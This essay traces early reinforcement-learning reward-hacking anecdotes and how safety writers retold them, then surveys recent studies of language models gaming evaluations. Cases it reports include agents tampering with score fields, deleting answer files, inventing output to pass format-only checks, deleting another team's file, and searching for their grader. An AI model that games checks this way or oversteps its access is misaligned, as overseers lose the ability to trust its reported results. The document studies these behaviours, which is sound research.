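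Finally, Irpan said he was sick of the paperclip maximiser stories people use to discuss the problem. In this thought experiment, someone gives a superintelligent AI the goal of making paperclips, and it turns everything it can reach into paperclips, including people. Irpan objected that such stories always invent a superhuman AI to reach their conclusion, when present-day examples of misbehaving optimisers "happen all the time". People can check the present-day examples, but these support only part of the paperclip story. The boat example shows that an agent can pursue the wrong objective very effectively, but it isn't evidence about whether a more capable system would resist correction.

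### What he wrote later

By August 2024 Irpan's views were closer to those of the people whose stories had annoyed him. In *switching to ai safety*, he accepted that a sufficiently strong system could develop a tendency to keep itself running even if its training objective didn't directly promote this, though he thought no model yet had the necessary awareness. He worked through a list of questions about how likely AI was to become transformative, seek power and succeed, and estimated a chance of about 2 percent that AI would "wreck everything". He thought a risk of that size was worth working on.

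According to the same post, people catch wrong objectives by watching closely what the model does, trying small examples and asking how far they can trust their measurements. These checks are enough to catch a boat going in circles on a screen, but Irpan doubted they would be enough for superhuman systems, whose work is hard to judge, or for systems that produce millions of items a second.

Irpan's fullest later statement about rewards is *late o1 thoughts*, from December 2024, after OpenAI had released o1, a language model trained to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Irpan (2024) compares two imaginary systems of equal ability. One learns mostly by supervised learning, with some RL at the end, while the other has a little supervised learning followed by a great deal of RL and search. He guesses that the first is 5 to 50 times as likely to be aligned, meaning that it does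 what people want, but makes no claim about the absolute odds. He writes that developers of the second put a lot of faith in the robustness of their reward function, and he calls RL and search "uniquely awful at learning the wrong goal, or finding holes in evaluation functions".

He thought that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of tuning chatbots on people's ratings, had worked partly because it kept models close to what they had learned from human text. Developers typically subtract a penalty from the reward:

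penalty = β × log(probability under the new model ÷ probability under the old model)

Here β sets how strict the penalty is. If tuning makes an answer ten times as likely, the penalty on that answer is about 2.3β. An answer that the original model would almost never have written therefore needs a high reward to outweigh the penalty for making it likely. Paulus and colleagues had used supervised training in much the same way, to keep their summariser's output close to natural language. Irpan added that developers had so far needed to steer language models only in shallow ways.

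As a warning of what happens without such a restraint, he recalled a 2017 Facebook experiment in which two programs, trained on human dialogues, negotiated over how to divide a set of items. The researchers then used RL to reward good deals, and with too much of it the conversations turned into nonsense, because nothing in the reward favoured readable English. They stopped that run and used a less aggressive method. Irpan found the alarmed press coverage silly at the time, but "less silly" after users reported stray Chinese and Sanskrit in summaries of o1's reasoning. He speculated that pressure to fit the reasoning into a limited budget had favoured compressed text that people can't read.

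In his April 2025 post *Who is AI For?*, Irpan discussed how AI developers choose their goals. He thought they had concentrated on programming partly because code is easy to evaluate. He complained that people say they want truth-seeking AI and then "define truth-seeking as passing unit tests", which are small programs that check whether a piece of code gives the expected output.

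## How did AI safety writers take up the examples, and do they fit today's language models?

Speakers were already showing the boat video in talks when Irpan wrote his essay, so AI safety writers did not need him to find it. He did more to make the Lego block example known, since Popov and colleagues had mentioned the flip only in passing.

In April 2018, two months after the essay, Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, published a list of cases of specification gaming, meaning behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving what the designer intended. She started with 30 examples from several earlier lists, thanked Irpan and others for collecting them, and received more from readers through an online form. A later copy of the list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has one column for the original paper and another for whoever passed the case on. The second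 column lists Irpan for the Lego block and for Thompson's circuit with its disconnected logic gate. It lists no one for the boat, whose entry links directly to OpenAI's post.

By April 2020 the collection had grown to about 60 examples. That month, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) used the Lego block as their first example of an AI system gaming its objective in *Specification gaming*, a post on DeepMind's blog. They cited Popov and colleagues' paper as the source, as Irpan had asked in his note of June 2018. His request may help explain why his name seldom appears beside the example, but that is an inference, and researchers would normally cite the original paper anyway.

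### The case for a long list

Krakovna found that people who heard a single example often replied that the designer could just close that loophole. A list of 50 examples made it easier to see that this approach would not scale. The list also gave people real cases to cite. One reader used to make up examples in conversation, without being sure that anything like them had ever happened.

The number of examples alone gives Krakovna's argument limited support, because each team could have fixed its loophole in an afternoon, and a list of hacks doesn't count the reward functions that worked. Cases in which a fix led to a new hack are better evidence. *Specification Gaming Examples* includes one from 2001 about digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate. The researcher wanted to stop them from copying too fast, so he tested each mutant in isolation and deleted it if it outpaced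 its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and "play dead" in it. When he randomised the test's inputs, they evolved to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their copying, so some still passed.

Krakovna's list includes only behaviour that was clearly a hack and leaves out solutions that were merely poor. Irpan had made nearly the same distinction, and it excludes his example of a HalfCheetah on its back, which he blamed on bad exploration. The list does include a different HalfCheetah example, from a 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues, in which the agent exploited the reward for forward speed until the simulator's numbers overflowed.

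Gaming a task is hard to distinguish from solving it in an unexpected way. In one entry, a simulated body with muscles and bones learned to run by hopping and diving, which looks more like an odd way of doing the task than a way around it. Thompson's circuit also did what he wanted. Krakovna and colleagues conceded in 2020 that unexpected solutions lie on a spectrum and that they had no objective way to divide it. They put Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised experts and proved pivotal in the game, at the good end. Because the list leaves out most of the failures that Irpan thought were the most common, nobody can use it to test his view that hacking is the exception.

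### Gaming the reward and tampering with it

Krakovna also used the examples to separate two problems. In reward gaming, the designer has written the wrong reward function, as with the boat. In reward tampering, the function is implemented incorrectly or is part of an environment that the agent can affect. Her example of tampering was an agent playing the Atari game Q\*bert that set off a bug, which made the platforms blink and gave the agent close to a million points.

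She knew of no agent that had taken control of the channel that delivers its reward, and suspected that the agents of the time had too few actions available. GenProg, which is on her own list and repairs programs by a kind of artificial evolution, comes close. It earned its score when the output matched a file of correct answers, but instead of producing those answers, it deleted the file and output nothing.

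In the 2020 post, Krakovna and colleagues treated simulator bugs as a separate class and used "tampering" only for cases where an agent changes the objective itself, such as a reward function stored on a computer or the preferences in a user's head. The distinction matters to designers because a better reward formula would have fixed the boat but would not stop an agent that can overwrite the formula's result, as language models that write and run code often can. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes an experiment in which models had to submit code inside a structured file. During ordinary RL, they learned exploits such as changing the score field instead of solving the task.

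Krakovna and colleagues also predicted that correct specification can matter more as RL algorithms improve. A very good algorithm may find an intricate solution to a slightly wrong specification, while a poorer one misses it and ends up closer to what the designer meant. They pointed out that the same behaviour is a good sign for someone who is only testing an algorithm, since it shows that the algorithm can find new ways to score. If they are right, Irpan's exception should become more common as agents get better, unless rewards improve too.

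### What changed in the retelling

The boat has a slightly different reward in each of the main accounts:

| Account | Year | What the agent earned reward for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2016 | The game's own score, which comes from hitting targets |
| Irpan | 2018 | Hitting checkpoints, and collecting power-ups that help the boat finish faster |
| Krakovna and colleagues | 2020 | Hitting green blocks, as a shaping reward |
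| Dharna and colleagues | 2026 | The game's own score, in an Atari game |

In the 2020 version, Krakovna and colleagues explain the boat differently, as an example of how shaping rewards can change the best policy if they are not potential-based. A reader would conclude that OpenAI had added a badly designed bonus to a reward for finishing, but OpenAI had added nothing to the game's score. Irpan had already classed the boat's reward as shaped in 2018, so the change may have started with him.

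In *AI Finds A Way* (August 2026), Dharna, Krakovna and colleagues set out to verify anecdotes of this kind. The paper includes 26, 16 of them with new first-hand accounts from the researchers involved. It quotes OpenAI's post about the boat at length, but mistakenly calls CoastRunners an Atari game and places it in the Arcade Learning Environment, the standard set of Atari games for RL research. OpenAI ran it in Universe. The error doesn't change the account of the boat's behaviour, but it makes the choice of reward look like a convention of Atari research, when it rested on OpenAI's own assumption.

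The Lego example also changed in retelling, in a detail that matters more. Popov and colleagues wrote only that they had measured from the wrong point on the brick. In *Specification Gaming Examples*, the arm earns its reward once the brick's bottom face passes a certain height, while in the 2020 post the reward is for the height itself. Flipping the brick is clearly a local optimum by Irpan's definition only in the post's version. The post also presents the faulty reward as the reward for the whole stacking task, although it was for an early stage. It leaves out that the arm did learn to stack.

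Even the bicycle example has changed. On the list the bicycle circles the goal, but in the original experiment it circled its starting point. These changes don't cast doubt on whether the events happened, but anyone arguing from the exact form of a reward should go back to the first account.

Dharna and colleagues conclude from the boat that a designer must judge a reward together with its environment. That lesson holds despite the Atari mistake, and another of their cases supports it better. In a set of battles based on the game StarCraft II, the designers rewarded a team of agents for damaging enemy units' health and shields. The shields of one race, the Protoss, grow back, so the agents learned to put off killing Protoss units, let their shields recover and damage them again. The same reward had no such loophole against enemies that could not recover. After the designers closed the loophole,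 the agents found a way to break the simulator.

### Is hacking still the exception?

The agents that Irpan saw get stuck had started with random movements. A language model starts RL after training on an enormous amount of text, so its first attempts are already sensible, and some may already be cheats. If a model learning to program tailors its code to the tests once in every 1,000 attempts, it will do so about 100 times in 100,000 attempts. If these attempts pass tests on problems that the model usually fails, RL can reinforce them. This suggests that getting stuck explains fewer failures than it did in 2018 and that faults in the reward explain more, though this is an inference from how the training works, not a measured result.

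Starting RL with a capable model doesn't guarantee reward hacking. For *Investigating reward hacking*, the research group EleutherAI built a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of loophole. For each kind, it wrote a checker that a model could fool and a secure checker to show when a model had done so. It then trained two of Alibaba's Qwen 3 models with RL. They learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless told to look for hacks. In one run, the gap between the two checkers' scores grew about a fifth as fast as the reward, and part of the gap came from genuine attempts that had bugs but passed weak tests.

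EleutherAI then set RL aside for the time being and fine-tuned models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit, before testing them on 13 others. When asked to find hacks, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35 percent. When not asked, GPT-OSS used them in about 25 percent of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5 percent. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen's tendency not to hack unprompted also explains why it learned slowly under RL. Judged by the reward alone, the Qwen models were in a local optimum, since a successful hack would also have earned reward on problems they could not solve, but this poor exploration worked in the designer's favour. In the IBM experiment, by contrast, models learned exploits in all four scenarios without being told to cheat, so the outcome seems to depend heavily on the model and the task.

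Most other tests measure how often a finished model cheats when researchers leave it an opening. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight such settings:

| Setting | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Withholding the link for ratings more often from an angry customer than from a friendly one |
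| Data entry | Making up an answer to a task whose description is missing |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a rival assistant more often than one about a different product |
| Sales | Recording an invalid sale to reach a quota |
| Coding (easy and hard) | Passing every test, including one with a wrong expected answer |
| Multiple choice (two versions) | Picking a wrong or harmful option because it scores highly |

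In the data-entry setting, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found an empty file where an article should have been. It opened the program that would check its work, found that the program tested only the format, and invented a summary in that format. Every frontier model in the study gamed its tasks at least some of the time in most of the settings.

To isolate the effect of RL, the researchers compared four pairs of open models before and after training in reasoning. The rate of gaming rose in all four pairs, by 32 to 170 percent in relative terms, so a rate of 10 percent would become about 13 to 27 percent. The smallest increase was in a pair whose first model had already learned from the written reasoning of other RL-trained models. On average, the rate rose by 301 percent in the coding settings and by 43 percent in the others. Some of the increase reflects ability more than inclination, because the earlier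 models sometimes made too little progress on the harder tasks to have a chance to cheat. That fits both the prediction in DeepMind's 2020 post and the idea that hacking was rare in 2018 because agents were weak.

Unlike the boat, which had trained on the score it exploited, these models were already trained when they were given the settings as new tasks. Their behaviour also depended on instructions, which the boat could not take. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues added an instruction not to use the particular exploit, gaming fell almost to zero in the sales setting, but much less in the coding settings.

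Cheating rates vary widely among newer models. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published rates for 20 models, each averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal 2026) gives details of the design and reports the highest rates, which were 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The scenarios came from 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 percent, with a range of 1.2 to 7.8, so small differences among the models that cheated least mean little.

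Gray Swan also counts more behavior as cheating than Irpan would. One agent, asked to free up space in shared file storage, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. That is a bad way to do the job, but not really the kind of clever trick Irpan had in mind.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks and found attempts to cheat in 7.8 to 14.1 percent of runs, according to 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report. The range makes it hard to say that better models cheat more. CyberScoop reports that the institute saw no link between a model's capability and its tendency to cheat, and that its researchers attributed the differences to how developers train their models. Anthropic, however, has written that reducing reward hacking in RL gets harder as models advance.

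Both can be true, because the 2020 prediction concerns a stronger algorithm working on the same faulty reward, while released models also differ in their rewards. Developers repair training tasks and train against cheating, and a low rate may reflect that work. These rates also don't settle Irpan's original question, because he was comparing hacks with other ways training can fail, and these tests count hacks in tasks where researchers deliberately made one possible.

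### Models that consider how they are scored

The boat's network had no information about who had set the score or what they wanted. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about tests and grading, and some reason about both while they work. OpenAI uses the term "reward-seeking" for a model that represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model could recognize that following its instructions would probably lower its score, and pursue the higher score instead.

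OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research tested models for reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking*, a July 2026 study. They tested, among others, an early and a late version from the RL training of OpenAI's o3, neither of which had gone through safety training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that when the models could run commands on a computer, they looked for traces of the grader in roughly a quarter to a third of samples, and the late version did so more often than the early one. Reasoning about the grader also became more common during RL. Apollo Research concludes that RL can increase reward-seeking.

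Searching for the grader is not in itself a hack, and the researchers say they cannot show that the written reasoning caused the models' behavior. The trend also may not carry over to released models. GPT-5.5, which did have safety training, reasoned about its grader less often overall than the late o3 version, and the researchers do not know why.
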